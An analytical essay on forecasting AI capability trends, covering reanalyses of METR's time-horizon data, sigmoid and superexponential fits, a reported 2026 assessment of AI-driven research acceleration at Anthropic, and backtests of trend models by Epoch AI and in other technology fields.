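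$$10\sum_t w_t\big[S_t\log p_t + (1-S_t)\log(1-p_t)\big] - \beta^2$$

Here $S_t$ is the observed success rate on task $t$, $p_t$ is the rate the curve predicts, and $w_t$ is a weight that reduces the influence of large families of similar tasks. The sum measures how well the curve fits. The β² at the end should not have been there.

The extra term makes steep curves costly, so every fitted curve came out slightly too flat. It puts no cost on *h*, however, so the curve could still shift sideways until its average prediction matched the model's average success rate. In effect it pivoted around the middle of the tasks. If it pivots at a task length $t_0$ where the model succeeds with probability $p_0$, the 50% time horizon follows from

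$$\log h = \log t_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

For a strong model, $p_0$ is above 50%, so the last term is positive and a smaller β makes *h* longer. For a weak model, the last term is negative, so a smaller β makes *h* shorter. If a model succeeds about half the time at the pivot, β has little effect on *h*.

A strong model that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks has a time horizon of 10.1 hours when β = 0.6. If the penalty lowers β to 0.55, the horizon rises to 12.4 hours, although the model's performance is the same. For a weak model that succeeds on 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 6.0 minutes to 4.8. The mistake raised the horizons of the newest models and lowered those of the oldest, which made the trend too steep.

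The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. This explains a small part of the acceleration. At one doubling every 89 days, a horizon doubles 8.2 times in two years. Cutting the final value by 20% removes 0.3 of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days.

METR regards other uncertainties as larger. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the estimated task lengths may also matter, since METR finds that only 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length, and in noisy data the longest estimates tend to be too long. Correcting for this might reduce the strongest models' horizons by 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. Even if only the latest models' horizons were cut by 60%, the doubling time would rise from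 89 days to only about 106. The size of the 2024 acceleration in METR's data is therefore uncertain, but none of these corrections alone removes it.

### A further break in 2026

In November 2026, METR published evidence of another acceleration, this time inside one company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. The material included test results for unreleased models, training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

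The central figure is METR's estimate that, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate is quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to a profile of Epoch AI, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to Epoch's public data, so the two indices are not directly comparable.

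The estimate depends on which models and benchmarks it includes. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

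METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model estimated their own speed-up at around 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered them with little effort and one person working faster does not necessarily speed up the whole company.

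Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining the speed-up would help other developers speed up too.

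Epoch's public data allow a partial check, though they leave out the unreleased models behind METR's higher estimate. In a trend fitted with a hinge at 1 October 2025, the successive best scores of Anthropic's models rise 13 points a year before that date and 18 points a year from then to June 2026. The later rate is 1.4 times the earlier one, but the change has a standard error of 2.6 points a year, so the data are compatible with anything from no acceleration to almost a doubling of the rate.

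Some of this increase was Anthropic catching up with the frontier. Its best model was 3 points behind at the end of September 2025 and almost a point ahead in June 2026. Fitting the same hinge to the records of all developers since o1-mini gives a slope only 1.3 times as steep after October 2025 as before. The doubling of Anthropic's slope is therefore not enough reason to double the slope in a forecast of the overall frontier.

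Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds a related effect in revenue. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the acceleration came from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue grew 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's grew 10-fold, so total growth rose as Anthropic's share of the revenue increased.

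In November 2026, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models. A jump alone does not match the data, but a jump combined with a moderate change of slope matches them quite well, with the later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's fitted trend rises 29 points a year. If the earlier rate was 29/1.9, or about 15 points a year, the trend with a jump would rise about 25 points a year afterward.

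Benchmark progress may also overstate progress on ordinary work. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's caveat that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the overstatement is already large. It finds that the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The finding may not hold for Anthropic, which had not released comparable data. In November, Epoch tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

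The ratio of the two slopes matters to Anthropic in practice because the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

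The trend estimate can't settle this, because its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of 2. METR also warns that growth during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. Treating a jump at Mythos as part of the slope would inflate it further.

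## Curves that agree about the past and disagree about the future

Trends of very different shapes can fit the same measurements about equally well, so a forecaster has to choose between them on other grounds. This problem arose in two reanalyses of METR's time horizons. One argued that progress may soon level off. The other found that the data could not distinguish exponential growth from faster-than-exponential growth.

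### A sigmoid through 15 models

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, challenged METR's finding of exponential growth with METR's own data. They took the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve,

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

where *h* is the time horizon, *d* the release date and γ the ceiling. Growth in hours speeds up until the inflection point and slows down after it. METR had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, more than five months before the last model in their data.

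A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so this date implies a low ceiling. METR's time horizon estimates at the time ranged from about 1.5 hours for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to about 2.25 hours for GPT-5 (August). Refitting the sigmoid to METR's published horizons gives a ceiling of about 3.5 hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts:

$$h(d) = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

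Here *b* is the capability of the base model and *r* is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. The idea is that base capabilities levelled off when further scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the total growing. If reasoning levels off too, growth will stop unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

The model has three versions, with *b* and *r* both sigmoids, both exponentials or both splines. In the sigmoid version, the base part has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning part on 6 June 2026. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens.

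To support the two-part model, the paper proves a theorem about a product of *k* sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product first grows like $e^{kx}$, then more slowly as each sigmoid levels off, and stops growing after the last one. The logarithm of a sigmoid always bends downward, and so does a sum of such logarithms, so a plain product of sigmoids can never speed up on a logarithmic scale, which METR's series did in 2024. The fitted model can speed up because its second factor is 1 + γ₂*r* and takes effect only with the first reasoning models.

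### Squared minutes

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by mean squared error on the 15 horizons. These errors are in squared minutes, so the last column gives their square roots, in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit optimises | Mean squared error | Root, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Squared error of the horizon | 27.37 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, sigmoid version | Probability of the task results | 203.69 | 14 |
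| METR's exponential | Squared error of the log horizon | 339.93 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, spline version | Probability of the task results | 511.80 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, exponential version | Probability of the task results | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The errors are not comparable, because only the first curve minimises the quantity in the table. The exponential version of the two-part model becomes METR's exponential when γ₂ = 0, so its error could not be larger if both curves were fitted to minimise that quantity. In the last row, it is more than eight times as large.

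Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest models almost all the weight in the fit. Missing GPT-5's horizon by a third adds far more error than missing GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of 100. In METR's exponential, the last four models account for more than nine tenths of the squared error. The sigmoid fits those four closely, but it puts GPT-4's horizon at roughly 20 seconds, when METR measured about 5 minutes, and GPT-2's at about a ten-thousandth of a second.

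More surprisingly, METR's exponential lies below all four of those models, so its large error reflects recent progress that was faster than the long-run trend. This is a reason to doubt that the slope has been constant since 2019, but it is hardly evidence of a slowdown.

When the exponential is fitted to minutes, as the sigmoid was, its mean squared error is about 90. Using the same criterion for both curves thus removes about four fifths of the gap between them, leaving a typical error of 9 minutes for the exponential and 5 for the sigmoid. METR (2026) notes that its error bars have usually been a factor of about 2 in each direction, so a horizon of 160 minutes would have a range of 80 to 320 minutes.

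The choice of scale probably also explains why METR and Ge and colleagues found such different inflection points. On a logarithmic scale, the 15 horizons bend slightly upward. A sigmoid can only bend downward on that scale, so the best-fitting one is nearly straight, with its inflection point far in the future. On a scale of minutes, the fit depends on the last few models, and the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max happened to be small for the time between their releases.

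Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They call the comparison unfair because the curves were fitted to different objectives, and note that their models have more parameters and that all the errors are in-sample. They still take the errors as a sign that sigmoid growth is more plausible than exponential growth within their two-part model.

### A spline that leans towards a plateau

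The spline version is the flexible trend model of the three, but it is less flexible than its name suggests. Each part has two breakpoints, which are the two ends of the curve. There are no knots in between, so each part is a single polynomial of degree 5, with six coefficients.

To limit overfitting, Ge and colleagues give the coefficients a random-walk prior,

$$\delta_i \sim N(\delta_{i-1}, \tau)$$

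so each coefficient is centred on the one before. For a polynomial of this kind over a period of length *L*, the slope at any date is 5/*L* times a weighted average of the steps $\delta_{i+1} - \delta_i$. The prior expects every step to be zero, which pulls the slope towards zero. It is the Bayesian form of a first-order penalty, which continues the last level and not the last slope.

The effect on a projection depends on where the spline's range ends, and the paper does not describe how it continues the spline past the data. If the range extends to the end of the forecast period, little data constrains the last coefficients, and the prior tends to flatten the curve. If the range ends at the last model in the data, the curve after that point could follow an unconstrained degree-5 polynomial, which can rise or fall steeply, or it could drop to zero, because B-splines are zero outside their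 range. In all of these cases, the shape of the projection would not be evidence about AI progress.

### What the next models scored

At short lead times, the sigmoid and METR's exponential barely differ. Six months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the sigmoid reaches 3.3 hours and the exponential 4.0. After three years, the sigmoid has risen only to 3.5 hours, while the exponential is above 90.

The next record-setting model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, came five days after the last model in the sample. METR estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, which is above the sigmoid's ceiling. But the 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR says the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

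Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours, when the sigmoid was at 3.1 hours and the exponential at 2.8. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its task suite in between. The estimate is also sensitive to results on very short tasks. It fell to 9 hours when METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, because the fitted curve became steeper. Using only private tasks and correcting for noise in the task lengths lowers the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, which is still well above both curves.

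METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that suite, so the figure is little help in judging how far the model exceeded that ceiling. But there is no sign of a plateau in the coverage of METR's November 2026 update either.

The two-part model allowed more growth. Each sigmoid can at most double after its inflection point, so the total had to grow less than fourfold after June 2026. The projection for that month was about 4.5 hours, close to METR's exponential, so the ceiling was below 18 hours. It was probably much lower, because the base part had passed its inflection point 18 months earlier.

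In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander puts the paper first in a list of forecasts that wrongly predicted a trend would flatten. He points out that the next model exceeded the sigmoid's forecast. That early miss is weaker evidence than he suggests, because METR's long-run exponential underestimated the model by about as much. Only the later models count specifically against a plateau.

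Ge and colleagues would answer that they never offered a forecast. They describe their aim as showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, call continued exponential growth plausible, and say that data alone cannot rule out either view. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps this disclaimer in its abstract and calls for stricter evaluation of AI forecasts, but its full title includes the claim that AI capabilities "Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

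The defence is right on the narrower point that, in early 2026, a good fit to 15 horizons did not establish that growth would continue. The fit also did not establish that a plateau was approaching, and the claim that the inflection point "has already passed" is stronger than a competing hypothesis needs.

### Four shapes with nearly the same score

The LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits every trend shape to the same task results in the same way, which avoids the problem of unequal criteria. It uses a statistical model from educational testing, in which each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Average difficulty rises with the logarithm of task length, though tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Ability over time follows a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a curve with a ceiling. A straight line in ability means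 that the time horizon grows exponentially.

The post compares the shapes by how well they predict left-out results. The score is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to these results, so higher is better. The four scores differ by at most about 6 points, which the author treats as a tie, but the forecasts differ by years.

| Shape of the trend | One-month horizon, mean date | 95% interval | 125-year horizon, mean date | 95% interval |
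|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Curve with a ceiling | Almost never | | Almost never | |

(The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which associates it with AI that could take over coding.)

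The curves' nearly equal leave-one-out scores are limited evidence about their forecasts, because these scores mostly test how well a trend model fills gaps. An AI model's results on all the other tasks already determine its ability quite well, so a curve could be badly wrong about 2028 without scoring worse.

The dates in the table show when the curves begin to diverge. Suppose a straight line and a quadratic start from the same horizon in December 2025, when the last model in the data came out, and each passes through its own mean dates. After six months, the quadratic's horizon is about a third longer than the line's. The gap reaches a factor of 2, METR's usual margin of error, after about a year and exceeds a factor of 20 after three years.

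Each interval in the table also assumes its curve has the correct shape. The straight line's interval for the date of a one-month horizon is 14 months wide and excludes the quadratic's mean date. A forecaster who gives the two shapes equal weight needs an interval of about two years, from spring 2027 to spring 2029. Even that is too narrow, because the analysis treats the human task times as exact. A statistician who works with METR said people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions.

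The author also tried a trend that becomes infinite at a finite date, known as a singularity. After fitting, the probability distribution for that date was almost the same as the prior, so anyone who reported it as an estimate would be reporting their own assumption.

A second disagreement in the post is about the level of the trend. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes. The reanalysis estimates 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate. METR staff disputed this, and the statistician's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models.

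Even a gap this large has a limited effect on the forecast, because an error in level shifts every date on a straight line by the same amount. Switching to the shorter 80% horizons under the straight line delays both the one-month and the 125-year dates by 20 months. The effect of an error in shape grows as the threshold rises. Switching from the straight line to the quadratic at 50% success brings the one-month date forward by 10 months and the 125-year date forward by 31.

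The main analysis starts with models from 2024, and a METR employee suggested that including data back to GPT-2 would make the curve shapes easier to tell apart. With all the data, the curves' scores differed even less, by about 3 points, but the older models showed a kink that none of the smooth curves could fit well.

Korenblit, a data science student, then fitted two joined straight lines. The break fell in early 2024, and the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. The weighted combination that best predicted left-out results had 64% of its weight on the kinked trend and 36% on the single straight line. Korenblit calls this "a lean, not a clear win".

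A kinked trend and a quadratic can both fit the faster progress after 2024. The kinked trend's forecast continues at the new slope, while the quadratic's slope keeps rising. The ECI records favour the kink, but the time-horizon data distinguish less clearly between the two.

### Whether doublings will get shorter

Growth is superexponential if the doubling time keeps shrinking. Jacob Hilton, a researcher in AI alignment theory, argued in 2025 that a superexponential fit to METR's data deserves no more than about 5% of the weight in a forecast. He thinks superexponential growth is fairly likely eventually, once AI speeds up its own development, but he objects to estimating it from the existing curve.

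His main reason is that the recent acceleration probably had a temporary cause, the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning from a low base. Another new technique could cause another acceleration, but the shape of the current one doesn't indicate when. He adds that complicated measures often speed up or slow down for temporary reasons, and that a straight line fits the logarithm of the horizon reasonably well anyway.

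Hilton also has a theoretical argument for exponential growth. A task twice as long gives a model feedback half as often, so training for it should take about twice as much compute. If compute grows exponentially, time horizons should too. Instead of the superexponential fit, he proposes fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale to as many years of data as the forecast looks ahead, so a one-year forecast would use the last year of data and a five-year forecast the last five. The slope should have wide error bars.

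A forecaster who worked on the timelines behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied that he mostly agreed about the data. The original forecast had given exponential and superexponential growth equal weight for a different reason, which was that later doublings of task length should be easier. Going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks takes new skills, such as planning and finding subtle bugs, but someone who can make steady progress for a million years would need hardly any new skills to continue for ten million.

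Hilton doubts that such general skills exist. A project of ten million years might be harder than ten projects of a million years, because someone has to combine the ten results. Both sides recognise that they are mostly comparing intuitions here.

Another participant argued that if AI becomes better than people at everything, its time horizon must reach infinity at some finite date, because there is no task length at which it falls behind. This doesn't follow from METR's definition, which is based on how often a system succeeds, whether or not people would do better. Hilton objected that no complex system is perfectly reliable. If a system succeeds on 99% of million-year tasks, it should succeed on about 90% of tasks made up of ten of these in a row, and on about half of those made up of 69. Its 50% horizon would then be enormous but finite, at about 69 million years. The *AI 2027* author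 accepted this as the main argument against a singularity, though he remained unsure.

The practical difficulty is that a slight shortening of doublings is invisible at first and later dominates everything. METR (2026) agrees that there is a good argument for superexponential growth eventually, but points out that the AI Futures Project's model is highly sensitive to its exact form, on which there is little data. Suppose the next doubling takes four months, and each one after that takes a fixed share of the time of the one before:

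| Each doubling takes | Growth in six months | In one year | In three years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 512-fold | never |
| 95% as long | 2.9-fold | 9-fold | 3,200-fold | 6.7 years |
| 90% as long | 2.9-fold | 10-fold | 3.8 million-fold | 3.3 years |

If the data followed one of these rows exactly for six months, a forecaster still couldn't tell which row was right, because the horizons would differ by only about 3% while METR's error bars span a factor of 2. Even after a year, the first and last rows are only 30% apart. Forecasters can safely ignore the dispute when forecasting up to a year ahead, but a three-year forecast depends almost entirely on a parameter that can't be estimated from the data.

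Evidence from outside the series is therefore more useful than a closer fit. In 2025 Hilton thought AI contributed too little to research to affect the trend, though he expected it to eventually. In its November 2026 assessment, METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's current speed-up to AI, which weakens that part of his case.

AI's progress in mathematics gives Hilton another reason to doubt his theoretical argument. Noam Brown, an AI researcher, had estimated that the time humans need to solve the problems AI could handle grew about tenfold a year, from five seconds for school problems to 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad. At that rate the next step would be about 15 hours, and he did not expect AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems before perhaps 2028. It happened much sooner than he expected. Hilton says careful evidence of superexponential growth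 in mathematics would count substantially against his argument.

That evidence does not exist yet. People announce the open problems AI solves but rarely the ones it fails to solve, and a solution may take far more computation than earlier benchmark runs. One reply noted that Epoch's index for mathematics shows no clear acceleration apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. Hilton answered that the index could rise linearly while the human time needed for the same problems grew superexponentially, because some problems that take people years may be comparatively easy for AI.

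## Do flexible models forecast better on data they have not seen

Backtests are a fairer way than in-sample fit to choose between curves that fit past data about equally well. Epoch AI published the largest backtest of AI capability forecasts in April 2026. In it, two straight lines forecast better than every smooth curve, but nearly all of the forecasts come after the same trend break.

### Eight curves on four measures

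Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML V2.

| Curve | Formula or rule | Slope after the last observation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant on each line |
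| Line with at most one break | The BIC decides whether to include the break | Stays at its latest value |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises steadily |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$ | Rises |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises faster and faster |
| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

The first training sets have at least four or five observations per curve. The first one for the ECI ends in June 2024. Epoch fits all eight curves to it, forecasts the later observations, then adds one observation and repeats. The main score is the RMSE over the six months after each training set ends, a lead time that Epoch chose in advance. Epoch reached the same broad conclusions with other versions of each series, such as one limited to the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

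The reasoning-split model gave the best forecasts across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests this benchmark did not show the acceleration because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. But the WeirdML series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect anyway.

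The ranking is not very firm. To check it, Epoch left out each observation in turn, or a tenth of the series at a time for daily data, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. In a series of 20 observations or fewer, a curve meets this threshold if removing a single observation puts it ahead. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on each measure, and Epoch concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

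### What one break can test

The reasoning split benefits from hindsight. Nobody could have drawn a line for reasoning models in June 2024, because the first ones came out that September, and the idea of splitting the series there came from seeing later results. Forecasting with the split also requires knowing which line each future model will belong to. The line with at most one break is a fairer test of flexibility, since its break is estimated from the scores alone, and it did not come first overall.

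The timing of the test also favours curves that bend upward. Wherever in 2024 the break is placed, hardly any of the six-month test periods end before it. The backtest therefore measures how well each curve forecasts when the trend accelerates, but gives almost no evidence of how much flexibility reduces accuracy when the slope stays the same.

Suppose each reading of the invented index has noise of 1 point, and a forecaster predicts the next two quarterly readings on each of six dates. Three dates are in the steady period (2, 2.25 and 2.5 years) and three are from the break onwards (3, 3.25 and 3.5 years).

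| Model | RMSE in the steady period | RMSE from the break onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Line through all readings | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Line through the last five | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The short line would do better in a backtest on the later dates, and the full line would do better in one on the earlier dates. Over a mixture of both, the short line has the smaller squared error if more than about 11% of the forecasts come from the later dates. Which line forecasts better therefore depends on how often breaks happen, and one break is little evidence of their frequency.

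Epoch AI constrained five of the eight curves so that they can only speed up. It did not test a damped trend, a sigmoid or a smoothing spline, so a forecaster can't judge from the results how well any of these would have done.

There are also fewer independent tests than training windows. Only three non-overlapping six-month periods fit between June 2024 and the study's publication. Across all four measures, that makes about a dozen tests, and many of the same AI models appear in several of them. Epoch's stability check doesn't address this, because the 2024 break remains in the data whichever observation is left out.

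The backtest also uses today's estimates of old scores. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), for example, raised the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The shorter doubling time raises a one-year forecast by a factor of about 1.5. A forecaster in 2025 had only the old values, so a backtest on the new ones shows what a curve would have predicted with data that was not available then.

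The ECI allows one small test of the forecasts on later data. The previous comparison of trend shapes used records up to June 2026, and by late November the best score had reached 173. The table moves each shape's January forecast back to late November. GPT-5.2's score rose by 1.7 points when Epoch re-estimated the index, so the last column subtracts 1.7 points from the new record as a rough correction.

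| Shape | BIC, data to June | Forecast for late November | Miss against 173 | Miss against 171.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, same slope | 47.5 | 165.1 | −7.9 | −6.2 |
| Straight line | 45.8 | 167.4 | −5.6 | −3.9 |
| Jump and new slope | 15.7 | 168.6 | −4.4 | −2.7 |
| Kink | 21.4 | 170.2 | −2.8 | −1.1 |
| Quadratic | 37.6 | 174.5 | +1.5 | +3.2 |

The two shapes with no change of slope gave the worst forecasts, with or without the correction. Among the other three, the one with the best BIC did not give the best forecasts, and whether the kink or the quadratic did better depends on the correction. This is a single record at a single lead time, so I would conclude only that allowing for the 2024 acceleration helped.

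### Splines and random walks remain untested

No published study appears to have backtested a smoothing spline, a random-walk slope or a Gaussian process on a frontier series of AI capabilities. A Gaussian process is a prior over whole curves, and the smoothing spline's prior is one example. Ge and colleagues fitted a spline to METR's horizons but reported only its in-sample error. Two papers come close, but neither forecasts the progress of successive models.

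In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) keep each AI model fixed and vary the date of the test material. They ran 19 open models on 12 collections of dated material, such as news questions, patents and medical abstracts, and forecast each model's accuracy on the next month's or year's items. Persistence, which repeats the latest score, had a smaller mean absolute error than the simplest method, which averages all past scores. The error was about a third smaller on yearly data and a fifth smaller on monthly data.

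They then tried five methods that model the path of the scores: a straight line, exponential smoothing with and without a damped trend, ARIMA (a standard family of time-series models) and Chronos-2, a large model trained on many time series. All five beat persistence on monthly data. Thomas and colleagues claim this only for monthly data, where they required at least 12 past observations, compared with five for yearly data.

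This is good evidence that time-series methods can help forecast AI scores, but forecasting a frontier is a different problem. A fixed model's accuracy drifts up on some material and down on other material, whereas a frontier only rises, so persistence (forecasting no change) would be a very weak baseline there. The monthly comparison could also draw on up to 190 model-dataset pairs, while the ECI has one frontier.

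The other paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), tests splines on held-out METR results, and they predict better than METR's own method. But these splines are fitted over task length, not calendar time. They replace the curve that converts a model's successes and failures into a time horizon. The improvement comes mostly from models of middling ability, and for most of the 26 individual models it is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

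### Forecasting through a capability score

Better measures of capability can also improve a forecast, without a more flexible trend. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested this on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models into four groups by release date. They then fitted their curves to the first group and predicted the second, fitted them to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

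One comparison used an S-shaped curve to predict each benchmark score from a single number. The RMSE was 0.146, or 14.6 percentage points, when that number was the model's release date, and 0.068 when it was a general capability score calculated from the model's results on the other benchmarks. This difference overstates the capability score's advantage for a forecaster, because nobody has a future model's results on other benchmarks.

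The more realistic comparison starts from information available beforehand and counts only frontier models. The forecaster can predict the benchmark score directly or in two steps. The two-step method extends a straight line to predict a capability measure, such as Elo (a rating based on which of two answers users prefer), and then converts that measure into a benchmark score.

| Route to the benchmark score | RMSE from release date | RMSE from training compute |
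|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the capability score | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Forecasting the capability score from the date, then benchmark performance from that score, cuts the error of the date-based forecast by about a third, even though the trend over time is still a straight line. The second step probably helps because it can use all the models, while a direct fit uses only the few that set records on each benchmark. An intermediate step can also increase the error, as the result for compute and Elo shows. With so few frontier models and some test periods as short as two months, these differences are only rough estimates.

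Pimpale and colleagues then used the Elo route to forecast January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They predicted 87% for the best agents and 54% for models in a simple agent without special tuning. In November 2025, Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best published score at the time. The benchmark's developers measured about 74% for the same model with a minimal agent.

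The forecast was 6 points too high for the best agents and about 20 points too low for simple agents, although the two simple agents were not identical. The larger error arose because the forecast put the gap between simple and elaborate agents at 33 points, when it had shrunk to about 7. The paper had warned that reasoning models might make its forecasts too conservative, which was true for simple agents. A more flexible trend in Elo would not have captured the narrowing of that gap.

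### Longer records from other fields

There is far more historical data on technology costs than on AI. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A formula in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year did nearly as well, because production tends to grow exponentially.

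Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the errors of such forecasts on 53 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of cost is a random walk with drift: it changes by the same amount each year on average, plus a random step. If the steps are independent with standard deviation *K*, and the forecaster estimates the slope from the last *m* yearly changes, the forecast variance at a lead time of τ years is

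$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future random steps and the second from error in the estimated slope. When the slope is estimated from five past changes, the two terms are equal at five years, and the second is twice the first at ten years. After an adjustment for correlation between successive steps, the formula described the backtest errors of many technologies well. The formula assumes that the level varies randomly but the true slope is constant, so its success is not evidence for models in which the slope also varies randomly.

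*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) provides a test closer to a frontier series. The study tracked the best commercial values of 204 properties of electronic components, such as memory speed, and predicted whether each frontier would advance by more than about 26% in the coming year. A simple model used four facts about the frontier's own history, and a richer one added 20 variables about competing products and manufacturers. Both models penalized the squares of their coefficients.

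The richer model did worse in 15 of 19 test years. On average, it was 4.2 percentage points less likely than the simpler model to rank a year with an advance above one without (95% interval 1.5 to 7.4). It also became overconfident. When it gave chances between 20% and 30%, advances followed only 10.7% of the time. Adding predictors differs from making a slope flexible, but both risk overfitting, which the penalty did not prevent here.

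The component frontiers also moved in jumps. In a detailed sample of 29 properties, 78% of spells of large improvement lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with a large gain, the first year contributed on average 79% of the total gain. Part of that share is inevitable, because the periods were selected for a large first gain. Still, a flexible trend that treated each jump as a new slope would have forecast far too much growth.

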